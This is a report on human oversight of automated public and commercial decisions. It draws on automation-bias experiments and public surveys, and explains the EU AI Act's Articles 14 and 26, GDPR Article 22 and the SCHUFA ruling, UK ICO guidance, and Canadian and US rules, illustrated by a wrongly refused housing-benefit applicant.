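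People who could not change anything chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Those who could make changes chose it 7 percentage points more often and reported more confidence in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

Their predictions were slightly worse. The estimates people could adjust missed the true result by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the untouched ones. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving them. But they were somewhat less likely to change the worst quarter of estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, than the rest (60% compared with 64%). They also changed these bad estimates by less, 9.6 percentiles on average compared with 11.3. When they changed an estimate, they made smaller changes to the algorithm's estimates than to nearly identical ones from a person, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation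 bias.

The participants generally thought oversight mattered. Asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75, and more than 30% answered 100.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions. The loss of accuracy was 0.6 percentiles on an error of more than 17, and most of the participants were students with no experience of the task. They also had the same nine facts as the model, so they could not tell when a student's actual score was far above or below what those facts suggested. The worst errors may therefore have been the hardest to see. A caseworker who can open the payslips is better placed to spot such errors. Sele and Chugunova note that expert monitors might do better, but might also take less notice of good advice.

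Higher uptake could in principle make up for the loss, but not here, because the alternative to the algorithm was equally accurate. If the algorithm were more accurate, some people would gain by switching to it. But if only 7 more people in 100 switch, and letting everyone adjust the results makes each person's results 0.6 percentiles less accurate, the algorithm would need a large advantage, between eight and nine percentiles, over whatever the switchers would otherwise have used for the average to break even.

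### From wanting oversight to providing it

Suppose the benefits agency's managers read the surveys and conclude that a caseworker should approve every refusal because the public wants a human involved. They still need an argument that connects the public's wish to this rule, and there are at least three.

One argument is about legitimacy. Someone who applies for housing benefit can't take the application to a rival agency. The officials who decide it act on the public's behalf, so if most of the public wants a human involved, they owe people at least a good reason for leaving one out. Henning and Langenbach hold that it is valuable in itself for public bodies to use procedures that most people consider fair, whatever effect this has on behaviour. The argument is weaker for private companies, but less so when their customers can't go elsewhere.

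A public body's procedure for reaching decisions is only one of the three sources of legitimacy that König and colleagues distinguish. The others are its results and the influence of the people affected. If the public likes having a caseworker involved but the caseworker makes the agency's decisions less accurate, the procedure improves at the expense of the results. The people surveyed may also not be the people affected. Most of the UK residents who chose between visa systems would never need a British visa.

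A more practical argument for oversight is that it makes people more likely to accept a system. Horvath and colleagues warn that people who have no confidence in a procedure may avoid the service or refuse to abide by its decisions. Henning and Langenbach add that officials who expect distrust may never introduce a tool that would have helped. Sele and Chugunova's participants were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust it. This gives deployers a reason to offer oversight, but it also gives them a reason to do anything else that gets people to accept the system. If the model is bad, greater acceptance means that its mistakes reach more people.

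The argument that people know their own interests seems the best of the three, within limits. Applicants know things about their lives that designers don't, such as what a month without rent money would do to them, or how hard it is to explain irregular pay on a form with one box for income. They are good judges of which mistakes would hurt most and how they want officials to treat them, but they may not know whether a caseworker's signature prevents those mistakes.

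The objection that the public's preferences are uninformed is strongest on this question of means. König and colleagues found that people had no clear standard for judging an algorithm's performance. Participants shown algorithms that predicted 5% to 15% of cases were no more inclined to reject them than participants shown algorithms that predicted 85% to 95%. In the first study, half the participants read that a human expert predicted only 2.1% of burglaries, and this made no difference to their choices. König and colleagues conclude that policymakers probably have a lot of leeway to present an algorithm as effective, which would let a deployer shape the public support it later cites.

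But this objection isn't enough to dismiss people's wish for oversight. The workshop participants were informed, at least compared with most voters, and they still wanted it. The experiments are a reason to doubt people's estimates of performance, but a much weaker reason to discount their wish for a hearing or an explanation, which they can judge for themselves.

The conflict with accuracy is harder to resolve. If people want accurate decisions more than they want a human involved, and the human makes decisions less accurate, then involving one works against what they want most. Sele and Chugunova suggest that their participants may have wanted human monitors anyway because they did not know that monitoring reduced accuracy, or because they would accept somewhat worse decisions to keep a human involved. In the first case, the designer should tell people how much oversight reduces accuracy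 and ask again. In the second, the designer should respect their choice, provided that they are the ones affected by the extra mistakes. In a benefits office they usually aren't. A survey respondent with a secure income loses nothing if a reviewer makes more mistakes, but an applicant may lose her flat if the reviewer wrongly overturns her approval.

Whether the two wishes conflict depends on the case. A reviewer who has information that the model lacks may make decisions more accurate, and then human review satisfies both. Managers can find out whether their own reviewers do this only by measuring the reviewers' work, not by surveying the public.

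The third objection is that a visible human can reassure people without protecting them. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, one version of the letter gave no reason except that the decision followed the applicable regulations. That sentence tells an applicant nothing, yet it raised the fairness ratings of both human and automated decisions. In the university case, people rated human decisions about as fair with this empty sentence as with reasons specific to the applicant. An official's signature also made decisions seem fairer, although the letters contained no evidence that the official had done more than sign them.

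False reassurance can do harm. An applicant who believes that a person has checked the decision to reject her may not appeal, and managers who believe it may not look for other safeguards. Similarly, participants in Sele and Chugunova's study who could adjust the estimates were more confident and less accurate than those who could not.

Public support is therefore a good reason to give people what they can judge for themselves. If applicants want notice that AI was involved, reasons they can understand, a person to talk to and a way to appeal, that is most of the reason to provide them. The remaining questions are what these things cost and how to make them work. Public support is also a good reason to require a deployer that wants no human involvement to explain why publicly.

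Public demand for human oversight doesn't show that a particular check catches errors, and it can't justify choosing a human reviewer over a safeguard that would prevent more harm. Nor can a lack of public demand justify leaving safeguards out, since a model that works badly for a small group may suit most voters very well. König and colleagues concluded that robust rules have to guarantee accountability because citizens are unlikely to insist on it, though their results could also have been used to argue that transparency is a luxury.

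The benefits agency could reasonably cite the surveys when it asks for money to hold hearings. To argue that the caseworker's signature protects against wrong refusals, it would need to know what share of them she catches.

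## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

If the benefits agency is in the European Union, the AI Act, a 2024 regulation, will soon require it to have people oversee its model, though it won't have to know what share of wrong refusals they catch. The Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of such products. The rest have uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, border control and access to essential public services such as housing benefit.

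Article 14 covers what a system must enable its overseers to do, which is mainly the provider's responsibility. Article 26 covers the deployer's duties.

### Article 14: what the system must make possible

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows no changes to this article. Its first paragraph requires providers to design the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The duty is to make oversight possible, so a provider could meet it even if the agency that buys the system never checks its outputs.

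Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A wrongful refusal of housing benefit can count as a harm to fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to housing assistance. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. If it built the model for people with regular wages, for instance, it should expect some agency to use it on the self-employed. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain once the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so a provider can't rely on reviewers to make up for a poor model.

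Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the benefits model, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the payslips next to the income estimate, and a measure for the agency might be a rule that a second caseworker reads every refusal that depends on one unusual payment. The provider has to identify the measures before it puts the system on the market, so an agency that receives a model with no information on oversight should ask the provider why it is missing.

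Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. The caseworker would have to know that the model handles irregular income badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on.
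- Interpret the output correctly. "Over the limit" tells a caseworker little if she can't see which payments the model counted.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The article refers to overseers in the plural, so one person probably doesn't need to be able to do all five. A caseworker could override refusals while only a manager at head office could switch the model off. If stopping the model in a benefits office also stopped all payments, tenants could lose their homes, so the safe state is presumably one in which staff go back to assessing applications by hand. Enough staff would still need to know how to do this.

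Article 14's item on automation bias is the weakest, because someone can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer says Article 14 anticipates this failure but cannot prevent it.

Paragraph 5 sets the article's only numerical requirement, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can get someone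 detained, so the exception removes the second check for some of the people who need it most.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support depend on the reviewer's organisation, so even a highly skilled caseworker can be useless as a check if her manager reverses every override. The article doesn't define "support", which is the closest it comes to mentioning time for oversight.

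The deployer must also monitor how the system operates. Suppose the analyst at head office notices the jump in refusals among people with irregular pay. If the agency then has reason to think the model may put people's rights at risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the model and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must report any serious incident immediately. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which should help it find other applicants with the same problem.

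As a public body, the agency must check that the model is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it isn't. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Most respondents in the British and American surveys wanted this kind of notice. Other provisions, including the EU's data protection law, determine whether an applicant can also demand an explanation or a new decision by a person.

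These requirements do not set the number of reviewers the agency must employ. Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

### Who is responsible when a reviewer misses an error

When the caseworker signs the wrong refusal, the division of responsibility depends on why she didn't stop the model's mistake. The table shows how the two articles apply to some possible reasons.

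| Why the wrong refusal went out | Relevant duty | Who probably fell short |
|---|---|---|
| The provider knew that the model counted one-off payments as regular income, but didn't tell the agency | Enable overseers to understand limitations (Article 14) | Provider |
| The screen gave the caseworker no way to see which payments the model had counted | Enable overseers to interpret the output (Article 14) | Provider |
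| The instructions described the problem, but the agency never trained her to look for it | Training (Article 26) | Agency |
| She doubted the result but had no power to change it | Authority (Article 26) | Agency |
| She had too many files to open the payslips | Support (Article 26), on a broad reading | Agency |
| She had the information, training, power and time, and still missed it | None that is obvious | Possibly nobody |

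In practice, the provider knows the model's faults but not the caseworkers' workload, and the agency may not know the faults. If the instructions call for "careful review" of every refusal and the agency allows two minutes for each, the agency can blame the vague instructions and the provider can blame the agency for ignoring them. A contract that states how long a proper review takes would prevent much of this argument. The provider could base the figure on trials with real caseworkers before the sale.

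Neither article puts a duty on the caseworker herself, although people in her position are the most likely to be blamed for a missed error, as King's found with health professionals. Her employer can still discipline her, and a refusal that breaks benefits law is unlawful even if both organisations complied with the AI Act.

A breach of the Act also doesn't guarantee the applicant compensation. As Bauer recounts, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme in February 2025. That directive would have made claims about harm from AI easier to prove. The EU also has a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026. Its rules on disclosure and presumptions of defect help claimants, but it mainly covers injuries and damage to property, so it would do little for a tenant whom a benefits agency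 wrongly refused.

### When the duties begin

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, and the core duties have not changed. Articles 14 and 26 have been law since 2024, but at the end of 2026 they don't yet bind the benefits agency or its provider.

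The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were late. But the new dates do not depend on the standards, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin come under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards, so a company could keep using an old hiring model for years without meeting Article 14. Legal 500 notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply even if their design doesn't change, so the benefits agency can't rely on this exemption indefinitely.

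### Human involvement and high-risk status

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on which systems are high-risk, an agency can't avoid the duties on the grounds that a caseworker makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning as follows: classification depends on the purpose and area for which the provider intends the system, and adding a person changes neither. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be a reason to stop treating a system as high-risk.

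Under the draft, AI systems that work together also count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the rules by selling one program that estimates income and another that compares the estimate with the limit.

Bauer describes the draft more narrowly. He says that involving a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output, which implies that a person who can overturn it might make a difference. Bauer is writing about Article 6(3), which exempts some systems in the listed areas, while Arthur Cox states a general principle, so they may be answering different questions. Neither account helps the benefits agency much. Its model recommends whether an applicant gets housing benefit, and a caseworker who signs whatever it recommends would be a poor basis for claiming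 an exemption.

The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines*. A final version does not seem to have appeared yet. Until one does, deployers would be safest assuming that a system in a listed area is high-risk, regardless of who signs the decisions.

### The missing European standard

Providers had expected harmonised standards to tell them what Article 14 involves in practice. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards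 in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

They have since finished one standard, which covers the provider's quality management system rather than oversight. Following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 alone, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A provider could therefore follow it fully and still have no official assurance that a caseworker can oversee its model.

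The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, put its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on sale on 7 August 2026 for 105.20 euros or more. The public could comment until 7 October. Two weeks later, the Parliament's researchers still listed the standard as under development.

The table of contents of DIN's draft includes headings on overload, the time within which a person must react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has headings on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, and the testing goes beyond the wording of Article 14. For biometric identification, the draft covers ways to keep the reviewers independent of each other, so it may explain what it means for two people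 to verify a match "separately".

Even when it is final, the standard will probably help providers more than deployers, because the committee wrote it mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An agency that wants to know how many caseworkers it needs may not find the answer there.

It matters who writes these standards because the committee may end up deciding much of what "effective" means in practice. In October 2025, the standards bodies agreed to speed up the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that they can now publish a draft without a final formal vote if the public enquiry vote is positive, and that they asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the texts. This should save time, but it also gives outsiders fewer chances to object. The European Ombudsman's *Commission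 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the secrecy of the process has also become a concern.

### One clause turned into practice

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), goes through Article 14 and suggests measures for each part. It came out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. One of its two running examples is a system that proposes how much aid a family should receive, which is similar to the housing-benefit case.

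On automation bias, the Act requires only that overseers can stay aware of the problem. The guide's most useful measure for this is a "forced error" mode, which AESIA suggests that the provider build into the system. When someone switches it on, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the aid example, it might propose an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. In a medical example, a doctor has to catch an unsuitable dose of insulin.

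The provider builds the mode and describes it in the manuals. The deployer uses it to test its staff before the system goes live and as part of their training, then analyses how they responded. AESIA also wants the training to end with an assessment of whether people have understood it. An inspector could then check compliance with the otherwise vague duty to be aware of a bias, since the deployer would have a record of which errors each official caught.

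AESIA would allow these seeded errors only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live work could harm a real person. This precaution is sensible, but officials who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so their results may overstate how many errors they catch in real files. The guide also sets no pass mark, so an agency could find that its caseworkers miss half the errors and still put the system into use.

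AESIA goes further than the Act on some points. It generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many decisions to approve, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. Article 14 doesn't require this, and a system with a human on the loop can comply if the arrangement suits its risks. AESIA also wants the system to record both what it proposed and what the official finally decided, which would let an agency see how often its reviewers override the model. Finally, it calls for a way to switch the system off immediately and a plan for keeping the service going.

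### What "effectively overseen" leaves open

Apart from requiring two people to verify biometric matches, Articles 14 and 26 set no numerical standards for oversight, such as a minimum detection rate, a minimum review time or a maximum number of files per reviewer. They also give no test for whether people can "effectively" oversee a system. Two agencies could buy the same model and give reviewers different amounts of time to check each refusal, ten minutes at one and thirty seconds at the other, and both could claim to comply.

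There are good reasons for leaving the numbers out. The same articles apply to insulin pumps, hiring software and border checks, and a review time that suits one of them would make no sense for another. A legal minimum detection rate could also do harm, because reviewers could meet it by overriding more often, even if that raised their false override rate. The legislators would have had to choose figures with little evidence, and changing a figure in an EU regulation takes years.

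Detailed rules about procedure have problems too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers turning Article 14 into a checklist, which would be simple to apply but might not reduce the risks the Act addresses. A complete checklist would also be very hard to write, since it could extend to the overseer's exact skills or how long anyone may do the job without a break. Even people trying to improve oversight tend to avoid figures. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), recommends "appropriate and sufficient time for review", which gives an agency little more guidance than Article 26 does.

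The objection to this flexibility is that vague duties favour whoever wants to spend least. Bauer argues that Article 14 requires a person who can really override the system, but that a regulator can observe only whether someone was given the job and trained for it. An agency with a training certificate for every caseworker may look better to an inspector than one that has found its caseworkers miss a third of the errors and is trying to fix it. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he stands to gain if people think compliance is hard to prove, but his point holds regardless, because an inspector can't tell from a signature whether anyone opened the payslips.

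The arguments for flexibility are strong against setting a single figure for all systems, but much weaker against a duty to measure. The EU could have required deployers to measure their reviewers' detection and false override rates and disclose them to regulators, while letting the acceptable level depend on the use. The Act already has a similar rule for the model alone. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the model's accuracy in the instructions, although the Act sets no minimum. No such duty covers the model and its reviewer together, even though applicants receive their joint decision.

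A duty to measure would burden small deployers. A town that refuses forty applications a year may see only two or three wrong refusals, far too few to estimate a detection rate. It would have to rely on seeded errors or on the provider's tests with reviewers elsewhere. Larger agencies don't have this problem, and they don't need to wait for a standard or a new law. An agency buying a model now can ask the provider for a forced-error mode, set its own minimum detection rate and decide beforehand what it will do if its caseworkers fall short.

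## Other laws and standards: when a person must take or review the decision

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act put duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems. An older kind of rule protects the people affected by limiting which decisions about them can be fully automated. Countries differ on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as fully automated.

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person must be able to give their point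 of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Under Article 22, a benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises it to fully automate its decisions and provides safeguards. This is because its applicants have no contract with it, and people who need the money for rent can't freely refuse consent.

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. On that reading, because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could avoid it by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it.

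### When a score is already a decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her and told it to erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

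The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more. The woman went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 applies to a decision that is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score. The score was automated because a computer produced it, and its effect was significant because, according to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception in Article 22 applies.

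The Court also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring to the woman, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how the scoring worked.

The CJEU held that the decision was made when the computer produced the score, so nothing a bank employee did afterwards could make it less automated. The court didn't decide how much work a person must do, so the ruling doesn't ban rubber-stamping. An analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how often banks followed the score. If a bank often lent to people with low scores, the same calculation might not count as a decision.

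How often people follow a score is an imperfect test of whether they are thinking for themselves. The careful reviewer described earlier follows 941 of the model's 1,000 recommendations, and her colleague who approves everything follows all 1,000. Both could be said to follow the model in almost all cases, but only the careful reviewer is checking it. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each had read and why they had agreed with the model.

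Applying SCHUFA to the benefits agency is also an inference. The case involved a scoring company and separate lenders, whereas the agency runs the model in its own office and could be asked to explain the whole decision. The worry about a gap in protection is therefore weaker, unless the provider refuses to tell the agency how the model works. But if the agency refuses almost every claim that the model recommends refusing, the argument from the facts is just as strong, and the agency would be unwise to assume that a person's signature takes its decisions outside Article 22.

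### What the UK means by "meaningful"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most types of significant decision, as long as they tell the person affected about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

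Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, still face stricter conditions. They need either explicit consent or a reason of substantial public interest, together with a basis in law or a contract. This matters for housing benefit because many applicants' files contain details of a disability.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, with Parliament's approval.

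The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if a person could have intervened but never did. For everyone else, the word "meaningful" seems to require more than an opportunity.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes what more it expects in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is short for automated decision-making), involvement must be active and "not just a token gesture". The person should:

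- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision about a person, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either. Organisations should also record how a human was involved.

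A reviewer can agree with the machine and still be meaningfully involved in the decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement because the manager considered the data before deciding.

The guidance would be easier to enforce if it specified what the record should contain. A note that a named caseworker "reviewed" the file shows little more than her signature. A log of the documents she opened and a sentence on why she agreed would show whether she had considered the relevant data, and would take her less than a minute to write.

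The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May. The final version was still to come in November, judging by the next steps listed in the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also coming, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The regulator's general position hasn't softened. According to Hunton's summary of *AdTech 3.0*, *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules.

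### How employers misjudged their own reviews

Organisations often overestimate how meaningful their reviews are. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected people by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that in practice many employers were letting the tools decide.

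In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and shows a manager the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but he reads the green candidates' answers carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Although he clicks on each red candidate, the ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

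So under one procedure, some people can get meaningful human involvement while others don't, and those who miss out are the people the system has rated poorly. An employer that reported the average time managers spent on an application could hide this completely. In the benefits agency, caseworkers might study borderline files but accept the model's result without much review when it estimates income far above the limit. The woman's file would be in the second group if her back wages were large enough.

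The ICO lets employers either make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a London local government technology body, and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review has two legal roles in the UK. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law can also require it.

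The ICO uses separate terms for the two kinds of human review. "Involvement" takes place before the decision, and "intervention" takes place afterwards, when the affected person asks for it. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), someone who intervenes needs much the same training and authority as someone involved from the start, as well as the original data and any new evidence the affected person supplies. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often these interventions change the decision, since frequent changes may indicate a problem with the system.

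An agency that claims its caseworkers are meaningfully involved in decisions doesn't have to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, so it has a reason to overstate their role. If the claim is false and nobody investigates, the applicant gets neither a proper review before the decision nor the right to demand one afterwards. LOTI and Shoosmiths note that other laws often still require review or transparency in the public sector. A refused applicant may also have a separate appeal under benefits law, but a job applicant often has no comparable protection.

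### Canada and the American states

Canada's federal government avoids part of this problem by basing its rule on the stakes of a decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since April 2020. Before using a system, a department answers a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels, from level I for decisions with minor, easily reversible effects to level IV for those with very serious, irreversible effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

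A department therefore can't lower the impact level by adding someone to click "approve". But the directive sets no minimum time for the final decision, so an official could make it carelessly. The directive also doesn't apply to provinces, cities or companies.

California's rules are closer to the UK's. The state's privacy agency issued regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care in which technology fully or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

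If nobody meets all three conditions, the business must give notice before using the technology and explain, on request, how it reached a decision. It must usually also let people opt out, though it can often instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The regulations bind larger businesses, so they would cover a big landlord that screens tenants but not a public benefits office.

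California's September 2026 law prohibits firing decisions made by AI alone. The effect of any such rule depends on what "alone" means. If a manager only had to click to approve the decision, an employer could comply without anyone asking why the system had selected that worker.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as originally passed, let people appeal adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature reconsidered the law before it took effect and in 2025 postponed it to the end of June 2026. Many guides still describe the 2024 version, so deployers in Colorado should work from the current statute.

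### The right to an explanation

Affected people can use a review only if they know what to challenge. When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

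Article 86 has no equivalent of "solely". The woman could ask for an explanation even if the caseworker had spent an hour on her file, so the agency can't avoid the duty by claiming a thorough review. But the article entitles her only to an explanation, which might help her win a new decision under another law. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It probably won't be much use before 2 December 2027, when the duties for systems in Annex III begin.

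The GDPR already provides something similar for solely automated decisions, letting people ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

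The ICO expects much the same in the UK. An explanation has to address the particular decision and the factors that contributed to it, rather than repeat the general description in a privacy notice. For the woman, that would mean a letter giving the back wages as the reason for the refusal.

### Standards and guidance for organisations

The two most widely cited AI risk standards are voluntary, and neither gives an affected person any rights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It recommends that organisations define who is responsible for overseeing each system, document and assess their oversight processes, and have a way to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. It also recommends that they let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes.

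ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI as a whole. It requires policies, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and impact, monitoring and internal audits. An outside body can certify that an organisation follows it. A certificate is a reasonable sign that somebody is in charge of AI at the agency, but it doesn't show that a caseworker read any particular file. Customers can make either standard binding by writing it into a contract.

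US federal agencies have firmer instructions. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave them a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum therefore covers such systems even if a human formally approves their recommendations. Agencies must test and monitor the systems, assess their impact, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people access to timely human review and an appeal. A senior official can waive some of these practices.

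### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must act | When | With what powers | Evidence of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Someone at the organisation responsible for an automated decision | After the decision, if the person asks | To intervene; the article gives no details | No set form, but the organisation must be able to show that it complied |
| UK: involvement | A trained reviewer | Before each decision takes effect | To change the outcome | A record of how the person was involved (recommended in draft guidance) |
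| UK: intervention | A qualified reviewer | On request after an automated decision, normally within a month | To change the decision | A record of how the person reviewed it (recommended in draft guidance) |
| Canada, levels III and IV | A federal official | Before the decision takes effect | To make the final decision | A published impact assessment of the system |
| California privacy rules | Someone able to interpret the output | Before the decision | To make or change the decision | A risk assessment of the system |
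| AI Act Article 86 | The deployer | On request after the decision | None over the decision | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| US federal memorandum | Trained staff | During use and, where appropriate, on appeal | To intervene | An impact assessment of the system |
| NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Whoever the organisation appoints | When its own policy requires | Those its policy gives | Documented processes, and audits under ISO/IEC 42001 |

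### A refusal approved in 20 seconds

Suppose the agency's log shows that the caseworker approved the refusal of the woman's application 20 seconds after opening her file and never opened the payslips. None of these rules sets a minimum review time. Twenty seconds may be enough for an application from someone who plainly lives outside the area, but it isn't enough here, because the mistake was in a document the caseworker hadn't opened.

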